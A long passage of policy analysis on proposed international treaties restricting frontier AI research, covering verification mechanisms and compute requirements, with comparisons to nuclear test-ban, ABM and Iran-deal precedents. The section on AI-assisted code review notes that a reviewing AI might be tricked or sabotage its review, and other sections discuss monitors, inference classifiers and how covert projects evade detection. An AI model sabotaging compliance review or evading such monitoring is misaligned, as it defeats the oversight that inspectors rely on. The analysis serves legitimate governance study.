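Under both treaties, an international office called the Research Controls division would classify every restricted activity as either Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prohibit Banned research, and they could not help it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The treaties would forbid many kinds of help so that nobody could avoid the ban by dividing a project among countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.

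Neither article gives a standard for choosing between the classes, so the hospital group's optimizer could be either legal under supervision or a crime, depending on which class it is put in.

Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries. The division could also propose changes to the definition of restricted research and to the line between the two classes. Under the November draft, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, on the same 30-day terms as the compute thresholds.

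This flexibility would let officials restrict follow-up work the same day someone published a method for training large models on home computers. But researchers planning a two-year project could not know what would be legal in its second year. The draft doesn't settle whether a change applies to work already under way.

The drafters' main precedent is the American treatment of nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, and it stays secret unless officials release it. The National Nuclear Security Administration makes the everyday decisions about which information is covered, and the Research Controls division would do the same for AI. Nuclear officials have an easier job, though, because hospitals, phone companies and other civilian organizations rarely need information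 about making weapons.

### Watching the researchers

Article IX, on verification, relies mainly on people. Each government would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and penalized violations. International inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* would also monitor researchers' whereabouts, a measure the November draft drops. The November draft also assigns the interviews to the United States and China, and allows a researcher's home state to oversee them.

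Scher and colleagues think that tracking a significant fraction of top researchers may be feasible because there are so few of them. They counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six leading models and used that count to estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If one interview took a working day including preparation, 25 interviewers could see all 5,000 staff once a year, and 350 could see all the conference attendees. The drafters estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic AI skills, which is too many to interview.

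Interviews can reveal the aim of research in a way that chip readings can't, but they can fail completely against a disciplined secret project, and they become less useful as AI systems take over the work. The drafters expect that foreign intelligence agencies would notice large efforts but might miss a few people pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware.

The November draft adds short-notice inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would keep running their own intelligence operations, which may be the stronger check.

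### Scher's catalog of 28 mechanisms

Scher uses the November draft as his framework. He sorts his 28 mechanisms into four groups by target and ranks those in each group by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks.

| Target | Mechanisms, in order of priority |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
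| Declared high-risk organizations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; compliance statements signed by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; researcher education; record-keeping; tests for unexplained capability gains; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for novel methods; monitoring of inference; review of training data; monitoring for restricted experiments; approved models only |
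| Spread of dangerous tools (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Scher says whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which already exist, are the best tools against covert projects. For declared organizations, he prefers automated methods because they could alert a human reviewer only when something looked wrong.

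**AI-assisted code review.** An AI system would read all the production and research code at a high-risk organization, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, so foreign inspectors would not see the rest. Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors must know that every required review happens, and they must trust the reviewing AI, which might be tricked, sabotage the review, or not be good enough.

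Inspectors could reduce the first problem on monitored chips by checking that the hash of each job's code matches a version the AI had reviewed. A job with no match would be evidence of evasion. The second problem depends on the wording of the ban. Under the book's treaty, the AI would mostly need to recognize that a program changes an optimizer and judge whether the change is meant to be an improvement. Under the November draft, it would also have to predict how well that optimizer works on models far larger than the one in the experiment. Checking the accuracy of those predictions would require running the large experiments.

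**Embedded auditors** would work full-time inside selected organizations, like the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could attend meetings and ask why a team had dropped one experiment and started another, so they could judge a team's purpose better than someone who only reads its logs. A laboratory would have good reason to resist them, since an auditor skilled enough to recognize a new training method could also pass it to a rival government. The November draft would send auditors to former AI laboratories and to projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, possibly including an ambitious radiology project at a hospital.

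**Inference monitoring** would run classifiers on prompts, tool calls and outputs. It would face all the earlier difficulties, including disguised requests, incomplete coverage and many false alarms when violations are rare. The Controlled class adds another, because the same session would be legal at one laboratory and illegal at another if the division had allowed only the first to study optimizers under supervision. The classifier's output would therefore mean little until someone compared it with a register of permits.

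**Review of training for novel methods**, Scher's check on covert projects that want to use monitored clusters, would require every algorithm in a training run to be either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The first condition is close to an activity rule, because a reviewer can compare an algorithm with a list without asking where it came from or why anyone invented it. The second again requires a forecast of whether the algorithm could be useful in frontier AI. It would help the hospital group, whose optimizer isn't on the November draft's list of approved techniques, only if reviewers were confident that the optimizer had no use in large models.

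Improvements to training data would be harder to detect than a new algorithm because the code might not change. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data or the subjects it covers, though inspectors would again need proof of which data a developer had used.

With computing and research both restricted, models should improve little, so inspectors could also investigate an unexplained jump in test scores as a possible breach. Scher does not treat such a jump as proof, because forecasts and tests of a model's abilities are both unreliable.

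Older methods, such as search warrants and whistleblower rewards, would matter most for finding hidden work. Researchers benefit from writing down ideas and results, so a search warrant could turn up an illegal project's notes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks a similar scheme might work for AI, along with asylum for informants' families, though the November draft warns that governments may see the payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

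### How much computing the forbidden research needs

Whether these methods could stop secret research depends partly on the size of the experiments. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogs 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the hardware. About half of the innovations took less capacity than eight H100s.

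| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, an optimizer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the Transformer's arithmetic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| FP8-LM, training with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide training among many chips | Negligible | 51 |

The AdamW experiments used only about 1.5 times as much computing as the optimizer experiment in this report's running example. Two of the most important ideas in modern AI therefore came from experiments that a single H100 could now repeat in a day or two. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computing in total, mostly because they were faster ways to compute the same result and needed only a brief test. Some of those tests, such as ZeRO's, still required many chips.

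Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. For the same reason, he adds, American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rivals' work on algorithms.

The "about half" figure is rougher for hardware than for operations. Eighteen of the 36 innovations, exactly half, took 10²¹ FLOP or less. But Barnett found hardware figures for only 23, of which 13 are clearly below eight H100s. Ten of the 13 innovations without hardware figures took more than 10²² FLOP, which eight H100s would need at least six weeks to perform at a third of their peak speed. The share that fits on eight H100s is between about a third and somewhat more than half, depending on how many of the innovations without figures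 would have fit.

His totals also leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovation built on, and later tests by other groups at larger scale, though researchers who had little computing would waste less of it. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of computing, the total required grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical such innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and a hidden project of that size would be much easier to find.

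### Ideas that prove themselves only at scale

Researchers can find an idea with few resources without knowing whether it works on a frontier model or benefiting much from it. Gundlach and colleagues began with an estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Spread evenly over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year.

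The researchers attribute most of the difference to innovations that help more as training grows. The clearest example is the Transformer, which replaced an earlier network design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 training runs, the researchers estimated the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains they could reconstruct came from the move to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data.

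Their own experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the larger figures depend on extrapolation. If those figures are right, a group with eight hidden H100s would gain much less from its discoveries than the historical trend suggests. It would need a large cluster to benefit fully, and inspectors are more likely to be watching large clusters. That makes checking monitored clusters for novel methods one of the more valuable items in Scher's catalog.

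This is weaker evidence that small groups can't make important discoveries. The Transformer, the researchers' main example of an idea that helps at large scale, already beat the older design in small experiments, and its inventors needed only eight Nvidia P100 chips. The optimizer is also a bad case for the ban. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam, a close relative of AdamW, kept about the same advantage over an older optimizer as training grew, so a small hidden experiment could have established that advantage.

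Past progress may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* accepts that algorithmic progress has favored large scales. In an extreme version of that pattern, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so even fully automated AI research would soon have to wait for more chips. But the paper offers another possible explanation: researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because computing was growing so fast. Similarly, Barnett suggests that caps might push researchers toward innovations that need less computing and help smaller systems.

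If the first explanation is right, a ceiling on computing would slow algorithmic progress too, and a research ban would add less. If the second is right, researchers facing a ceiling would turn to small-scale methods, and the ban would matter much more. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is right, because computing grew throughout the period.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

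Even people who want a ban on dangerous AI can object to vague wording. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) argues that a law can't simply ban AI that might cause human extinction, because nobody could prove a breach until it was too late. The essay recommends banning precise precursors, as nuclear rules do with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and punishing breaches regardless of intent. Otherwise, it predicts, companies would follow the ban's wording while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do with tax law.

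Both drafts restrict precursors, so they partly meet this objection. The book's list comes closer to a bright line. The November draft identifies precursors by whether they bring superintelligence materially closer, which nobody can measure. But the essay's suggestions, such as testing whether an AI can copy itself, acquire resources or deceive systematically, would apply to finished models, too late to stop the research that produced those abilities. The drafters mostly answer the objection through an institution, by letting researchers ask the division for a ruling before they start.

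A second objection is that fear of prosecution would discourage lawful work. Some deterrence is intended. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, even without perfect detection, though he calls the figure speculative. But the ban would also deter researchers whose lawful work is close to what it prohibits. Under the book's third condition, a university group using hand-written rules to schedule aircraft would be doing restricted research because its AI is not machine learning.

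Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it as a practical necessity because a limit on computing alone would not hold for long. Besides the steady progress and sudden jumps already described, they worry about kinds of AI that need far less computing than today's, which the chip controls would fail to stop. They hope the ban would do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within it. Their narrower second version would do less harm outside AI than the first, though the hospital and phone examples suggest that the harm would not be negligible under either.

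Some of their precedents are also warnings. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. American arms-export rules held back private work on cryptography until 1996, and officials placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. Cryptography now protects ordinary online payments, so the episode shows that governments can restrict a general-purpose field, and that doing so can hold back useful technology.

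Others object that the halt would give up AI's help in making AI safe. If research agents could automate alignment research, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI systems able to do this might be misaligned or unable to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They argue that nobody should be confident in the plan when the stakes include extinction, though they don't claim it must fail. This is a stronger reason not to build more capable models than to stop existing agents from doing interpretability work. The drafts would let the division decide whether to allow that work.

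The most serious objection is that a government with the power to track researchers, read their code and decide which ideas they may teach could use it against its critics. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarians could misuse parts of the agreement, but they consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, and point out that governments already conduct surveillance and restrict nuclear research.

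That comparison persuades only people who think superintelligence is fairly close. To anyone who doubts it, the surveillance is a certain harm, while the concentration of power is a remote one. The safeguards would also protect some countries better than others. The United States and China could each veto a permanent change to the boundaries, while researchers elsewhere would depend on a government that has a representative in the division but no veto.

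## Nuclear test limits and the ABM Treaty

The research ban in Article VIII could cover an idea that exists only in a researcher's notes. American and Soviet negotiators rarely attempted anything like that during the Cold War. They tended to prohibit work only once it produced evidence that the other country could collect, and they left earlier stages lawful even when the military aim was obvious.

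### Tests underground

A nuclear explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can sample. An underground explosion mostly produces seismic waves, which can be mistaken for those of an earthquake. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests. One disagreement was over how many inspections a year to allow for checking doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three and Washington wanted seven, according to Daley's essay in War on the Rocks. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from seismologists. Each inspection also gave the visitors a chance to spy.

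The talks on a full ban failed. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed later that year prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Because the ban covers every nuclear explosion in those places, judging compliance does not require knowing an explosion's purpose. Underground tests remained legal, and both countries moved their weapons testing underground.

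### Measuring 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibits underground tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, both countries had conducted many larger tests in the 1960s, so the limit stopped an existing practice. They could still test smaller weapons, and smaller parts of larger ones, as often as they liked.

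A seismologist in another country can estimate yield from the magnitude of the seismic waves. The usual relation is

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is a slope and a is a constant that depends on the rock at the test site. Solving for yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). Since the magnitude sits in an exponent, a small error in it becomes a large error in yield. With a slope of 0.75, a typical value, an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons could look like any of these:

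| Error in magnitude | Error in yield | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 times | 110 to 204 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 1.85 times | 81 to 277 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 60 to 377 kilotons |

More seismic stations reduce random error but don't correct a wrong value of the constant a. The correct value depends on the rock at the test site, because hard rock transmits the waves better than loose or dry rock. A government that applied the constant from its own test site to a rival's could overestimate the yield of every explosion there by the same factor, and accuse the rival of exceeding the limit when it had not.

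The hydrodynamic method avoids most of this problem. For a moment after the explosion, the shock is so strong that rock flows like a liquid, and the speed of the shock front depends mainly on the yield. Instruments in the ground track the front, but they have to be very close to the explosion. The protocol to a companion treaty of 1976 defines the measurement zone as reaching, in meters, ten times the cube root of the planned yield in kilotons. For a 150-kiloton test, that puts the instruments within about 53 meters of another country's nuclear device.

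The two governments took a long time to accept such visits. They announced separately in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty at the time. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiments, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments with bringing about ratification. In June 1990 the governments agreed on new protocols, which provide for seismic and hydrodynamic measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect on December 11, 1990. By then the ceiling had existed for 16 years without a binding, agreed way to check it. Because the measurements started at a third of the ceiling, a party could not avoid them for a test near the ceiling by modestly understating its planned yield.

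### Explosions for peaceful purposes

In the 1970s some engineers still hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals or free natural gas. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* says there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a device for such work and that of a weapon. A ceiling on weapons tests alone would therefore have encouraged both sides to relabel their largest tests as engineering.

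The 1976 treaty classifies underground nuclear explosions by location. Any explosion outside the declared weapons test sites counts as peaceful. Any explosion that tests a device under development must take place at a test site, where it counts as a weapons test. Both kinds have the same 150-kiloton limit, so relabelling a test would not have allowed a bigger one.

Article III also includes a purpose-based rule, banning "any explosion which does not carry out a peaceful application" (copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A state could have breached this rule by digging a hole it had no use for in order to study the device. Records of place and yield would not have revealed the breach, but they limited what the state could gain from it, because it could lawfully have tested the same device at its own test site.

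Engineering projects that needed a row of charges raised the measuring problem again, because the charges' seismic signals overlap. The treaty allows a group to total up to 1,500 kilotons, ten times the limit for a single charge, but a group above 150 kilotons is lawful only if the other side can identify and measure each charge. Because a large cavity muffles the seismic signal, the protocol also restricts explosions above 35 kilotons in cavities larger than 20,000 cubic meters, which would need their own agreed checks.

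A country planning an explosion above 35 kilotons had to notify the other country at least 180 days before putting the explosive in the ground. The other country then had 30 days to say whether it would measure the yield or inspect the site. It later received the planned time of detonation to within a tenth of a second. If its instruments failed, the explosion could still go ahead.

This arrangement prohibited some legitimate engineering. A canal project that needed one 200-kiloton explosion was illegal even if its purpose was peaceful, and the treaty committed the parties only to considering explosions above the limit at a later date.

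The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further, using the 1963 wording to prohibit any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion" anywhere (Article I). Peaceful explosions could be allowed only if a review conference agreed by consensus to recommend an amendment that precluded military benefits, and the parties then adopted it. The treaty is not in force, and Wikipedia's entry *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine states that must still ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia.

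The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows weapons scientists to simulate warheads on computers. It also allows subcritical experiments, which use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both directly serve nuclear weapons, so a ban on weapons research would cover them, but the treaty does not because neither is a nuclear explosion. Simulation would also be hard to police, since it leaves no signal outside the computer, although the Iran nuclear deal did later prohibit weapons-design modeling. The treaty's limit is clear in principle but hard to verify. A chain reaction that releases a tiny amount of energy breaks the treaty, but from another country it may look exactly like a subcritical experiment.

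### Missile defense and the laboratory door

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, limited defenses against long-range missiles. Each side could keep a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Article V also required both sides "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

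Deploying a missile defense is visible, but "develop" could cover work as early as an engineer's first drawings. The State Department's explanation of Article V, sent to President Nixon with the treaty, did not define the word (U.S. Department of State, 1972). At Senate hearings that summer, US officials said that development began with field testing of a prototype or a breadboard model, which is a rough working assembly of the parts, so laboratory work remained legal.

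The reason was verification. Each side checked the treaty with its own satellites and other intelligence systems, without inspectors, and the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* notes that neither could verify what happened behind closed doors. According to Bunn's *How the ABM Treaty Works* (1990), Soviet negotiators accepted the definition implicitly, but the two sides never wrote down a shared interpretation.

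Both governments later tried to move the line. In 1985 the Soviet Union sought a ban that would have covered research too. It was alarmed by President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large missile defense research program that included weapons in space. A CIA analysis of later Soviet proposals found that their definition of development still covered building and testing mockups and models of space-based defenses. According to *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986), by late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was arguing that nothing should be allowed outside the laboratory, and Reagan that nothing short of deployment should be banned. Compliance with Gorbachev's version would have been very hard to check. Reagan's would have let a country finish and test a complete system without breaking any rule.

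### The dispute over lasers

The most serious dispute over the ABM Treaty's wording in the 1980s was about whether it allowed the development and testing of defenses based on new physical concepts. On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that it did, as Harbour records in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*. This interpretation would have exempted lasers and particle beams in orbit from Article V.

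The argument was about how to read Article II, which defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read the list as part of the definition, so he concluded that a laser was not an ABM component and Article V did not apply to it. He also relied on Agreed Statement D, a side agreement that provides for talks about limits if systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future". This seemed to imply that creating them was lawful.

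Supporters of the older reading answered that Article II defines a system by its function and that "currently" introduces examples. They explained Agreed Statement D by pointing out that the treaty allows development of fixed, land-based systems, so a country could lawfully create a laser on the ground and would then need agreement before deploying it. Nixon had secretly instructed the negotiators to seek a ban on mobile systems using any technology. In the 1972 hearings, according to Frye, Senator Henry Jackson established that lasers would be lawful at ground test sites but not on mobile or space-based platforms. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty for that reason.

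The evidence Bunn assembles favors the older reading, though he wanted to preserve the treaty and the negotiating record he used consists largely of American accounts. Every senior US negotiator except Paul Nitze rejected the new reading, and Nitze had upheld the older one until 1985. Sofaer had to withdraw his claim that the Senate record supported him.

The dispute continued despite good evidence. Secretary of State George Shultz said within days that tests would keep to the stricter reading for the time being. Congress, led by Senator Sam Nunn, then barred funding from late 1987 for tests that went beyond that reading. But the Reagan administration kept claiming the right to use the broad reading, which held up a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons for years, and the first Bush administration maintained the claim. A satellite might have detected a laser firing in orbit, but could not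 have settled whether the laser was a "component" under the treaty.

### Tests just inside the line

The Defense Department also looked for tests that the stricter reading would allow. It planned an orbiting laser called Zenith Star, which would attack accelerating rockets in space. The treaty banned such a test against anything flying like a long-range missile. The department argued that its targets would not fly that way, because they would be closer to the laser, move more slowly relative to it, and accelerate downward instead of upward. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief US negotiator, said an earlier compliance report made him feel as if he "was reading the work of expert tax lawyers".

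Another plan was to launch a weapon from a permitted site on land and test it as it fell back to earth. The department reasoned that the weapon would not be based in space because it would never enter orbit.

Bunn's remedy was to limit measurable performance, as the treaty already did for certain large radars. The parties had agreed not to build new radars of this kind for most purposes if average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters exceeded three million, the rating of an American radar then under construction in North Dakota. Bunn warned that engineers could tune a test to fall just under such a limit, so he wanted limits far below what a working defense would need. He also suggested two levels, a lower one that would require notice and discussion and a higher one that would prohibit the test.

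The treaty also limited early-warning radars by location. A radar that spots incoming missiles can also guide interceptors, so the parties agreed to build new ones only on the edges of their territory, facing outward, where they would be poorly placed to direct a defense of the interior. When the Soviet Union built one inland near Krasnoyarsk, the United States called it a violation in 1984. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. They eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Its location was plain to see, but the dispute was prolonged because the exception for space tracking depended on the radar's purpose.

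### What carries over to limits on training compute

The training thresholds in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already form two levels like Bunn's. Unlike the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, however, the draft makes exceptions for fields such as medicine, which gives developers a reason to describe general models as medical. Drafters who copied the treaty would apply one ceiling to every training run. They would lose some useful medical models, much as the 1976 negotiators gave up large nuclear charges for digging canals, but inspectors would never have to decide what a model was for.

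Governments could also copy the Joint Verification Experiments. Each could run a training job of known size in its own data center and see how closely the other's inspectors estimated it. That would produce an agreed margin of error before anyone had to make an accusation, and it might expose a systematic mistake like the one that differences in rock cause in seismic estimates of test yields.

A rule modeled on the ABM Treaty would leave small experiments alone and apply once a developer used a new method in a large training run, much like the review of monitored clusters that Scher recommends. This threshold suited missile defense because a weapon meant for space eventually had to leave the laboratory, but a developer can show that an optimizer works on a few chips without being observed.

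The evidence also differs, because a nuclear test sends seismic waves to other countries whether or not the tester cooperates, while a training run sends out no comparable signal. Inspectors would therefore need something like the hydrodynamic method from the start, with instruments inside the other side's most sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such access only as the Cold War was ending.

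A kiloton also means the same thing every year, whereas a compute ceiling weakens as algorithms improve. The ABM Treaty is a closer match on this point because by 1990 infrared sensors were already replacing some of the radars it limited.

Daley considers the comparison useful for method but weak on strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons, and a race for a lasting lead in AI may offer no such basis. Countries would also have much less time to respond if one left a compute agreement. The Soviet Union spent 12 years modernizing a single site of 100 interceptors around Moscow, so when the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, a large nationwide defense was still years away. A country with one large data center could exceed the training ceiling within hours of leaving a compute agreement.

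## The list of weapons-design activities in the Iran nuclear deal

The Cold War treaties on testing and missile defense mostly left weapons design unregulated. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricted it directly with a short list of activities that Iran agreed to avoid. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Most of the limits were quantities that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body, could count. For example, Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) at its Natanz plant and keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%. The list of weapons-design activities, in Section T of the deal's first annex, covered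 research instead.

### From a pledge to a list

The text of the deal, the UN Security Council's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), prohibits work on nuclear weapons in three places, each more specific than the last. In the preamble, Iran renews its promise never to build or obtain a nuclear weapon, which gives an inspector nothing specific to look for. Paragraph 16 bans activities, including research, that "could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device". This is an expected-effect test with a very low bar, since a lot of ordinary physics could contribute. But the paragraph ends "as specified in Annex I", and Section T of that annex gives most of the details.

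The list filled a gap in the IAEA's powers. A country with enough enriched uranium for a bomb still needs the parts that make the uranium explode, and engineers can develop many of those parts without using nuclear material. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, noted in a review of Iran's compliance that the IAEA had usually considered its authority over such work limited unless the work was linked to nuclear material.

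### The four items

An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until a runaway chain reaction is possible. Each item in Section T covers a step in designing such a bomb.

| Item | Part in a bomb's design | Exceptions | Evidence an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | Predicting whether a design will work | None | Code, results, scientific papers |
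| Multi-point explosive detonation systems | Setting off the explosive in many places at once, so that it squeezes the core evenly | Non-nuclear uses, with approval and monitoring | Hardware, test sites |
| Explosive diagnostic systems (streak, framing and flash x-ray cameras) | Recording test explosions that last millionths of a second | Non-nuclear uses, with approval and monitoring | The cameras and their purchase records |
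| Explosively driven neutron sources, and specialized materials for them | Supplying neutrons to start the chain reaction | None | Hardware, unusual materials |

Section T covers designing, developing, acquiring and using each item, so Iran could breach it just by buying a forbidden camera. In that respect it works as an activity-based rule. But the second and third items apply only to equipment "suitable" for a nuclear device, and deciding what is suitable requires technical judgment. The exceptions also depend on a "non-nuclear" purpose.

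Those exceptions exist because the equipment has lawful uses. Blanc (2017) points out in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point detonation. Such a laboratory in Iran would have needed advance approval from the Joint Commission, which had eight members: Iran, the six other countries and the EU. The commission decided these requests by consensus, so any member could have blocked an oil company's request. Its work was confidential, so outsiders could not easily tell what it had approved.

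### Modeling a bomb on a computer

Of the four items, computer modeling is closest to automated AI research. A detonation system has to be built somewhere and eventually set off, but a simulation can run on a university's computers and leave only files. The deal required a statement of the buyer, location and intended use for imports of sensitive equipment, and exporting countries could check that use afterwards, but a physicist who modifies freely available code at home files no such statement.

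Even agencies with access to secret intelligence gave different dates for the end of Iran's modeling. Blanc writes that American intelligence regularly reaffirmed its 2007 finding that Iran had stopped its weapons program, including the activities on the list, in 2003. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA concluded that computer modeling of implosion and nuclear yield continued until 2009. The agencies may have been judging different things, since a few people running simulations may not amount to a weapons program.

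For *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) searched for breaches in several hundred recent Iranian scientific papers. They examined 157 that discussed technology relevant to weapons, with an emphasis on modeling. The papers, which came from many universities, described modified open-source codes, work on supercomputers and codes that researchers had improved with experimental results. They say such modeling is easy to disguise with cover stories, and they conclude that Iran was likely violating the first item on the list.

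That is the judgment of a private institute, and the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers picked the 157 papers because they looked relevant, so the number doesn't show how common such work is. The item bans models that "simulate nuclear explosive devices", but much of the work concerned materials and reactions that also matter in reactors or conventional weapons. Calculating how a metal behaves under shock could help a bomb designer without simulating a bomb. A team could do much of the useful work in pieces, none of which clearly breaks the rule. Nearly identical code could serve a lawful aim or a forbidden one, as with the optimizer in the earlier example.

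Failing to detect a weapons simulation matters less than failing to detect a banned AI experiment. A country with a perfect bomb design still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the deal limited both in ways that inspectors could check by counting. A successful AI experiment may itself produce the improvement that the ban was meant to prevent.

### The 2017 dispute over inspection

Section T includes no method for verifying compliance. The IAEA's quarterly reports on the deal did not mention the section until June 2017, when the agency said only that its monitoring included it. That September, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said "our tools are limited", according to VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017), a copy of a Reuters report. He said Iran had promised in other parts of the deal to submit declarations, put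 activities under safeguards or allow access, but he saw no such promise in Section T. He wanted the Joint Commission to discuss the matter and said clearer definitions of the technology would help.

Russia held that there was nothing to clarify. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the IAEA had no mandate to verify the section and that it was "impossible to strengthen what does not exist", in *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's Remarks to the Media at the Moscow Nonproliferation* (Lavrov, 2017). He objected more broadly to the IAEA checking military activities that did not involve nuclear material. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, told TASS that Russia would nevertheless discuss the question in the Joint Commission.

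The US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, complained that some countries were trying to shield Iran from inspection. "Without inspections, the Iran deal is an empty promise", she said in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017). The administration she represented wanted to renegotiate the deal or leave it, and the argument over Section T became part of that campaign. Erästö notes in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* that the IAEA itself had not questioned Iran's compliance with the section.

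The deal's text supports the IAEA's authority to verify these restrictions. Under the preamble, the IAEA is asked to verify the deal's nuclear-related measures, and under the section on access, it can ask about any "activities inconsistent with" the deal at undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request for access, five of the Joint Commission's eight members could decide what Iran must do, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could have outvoted Iran, Russia and China. The process could take up to 24 days from the request, which would give Iran enough time to delete a computer simulation.

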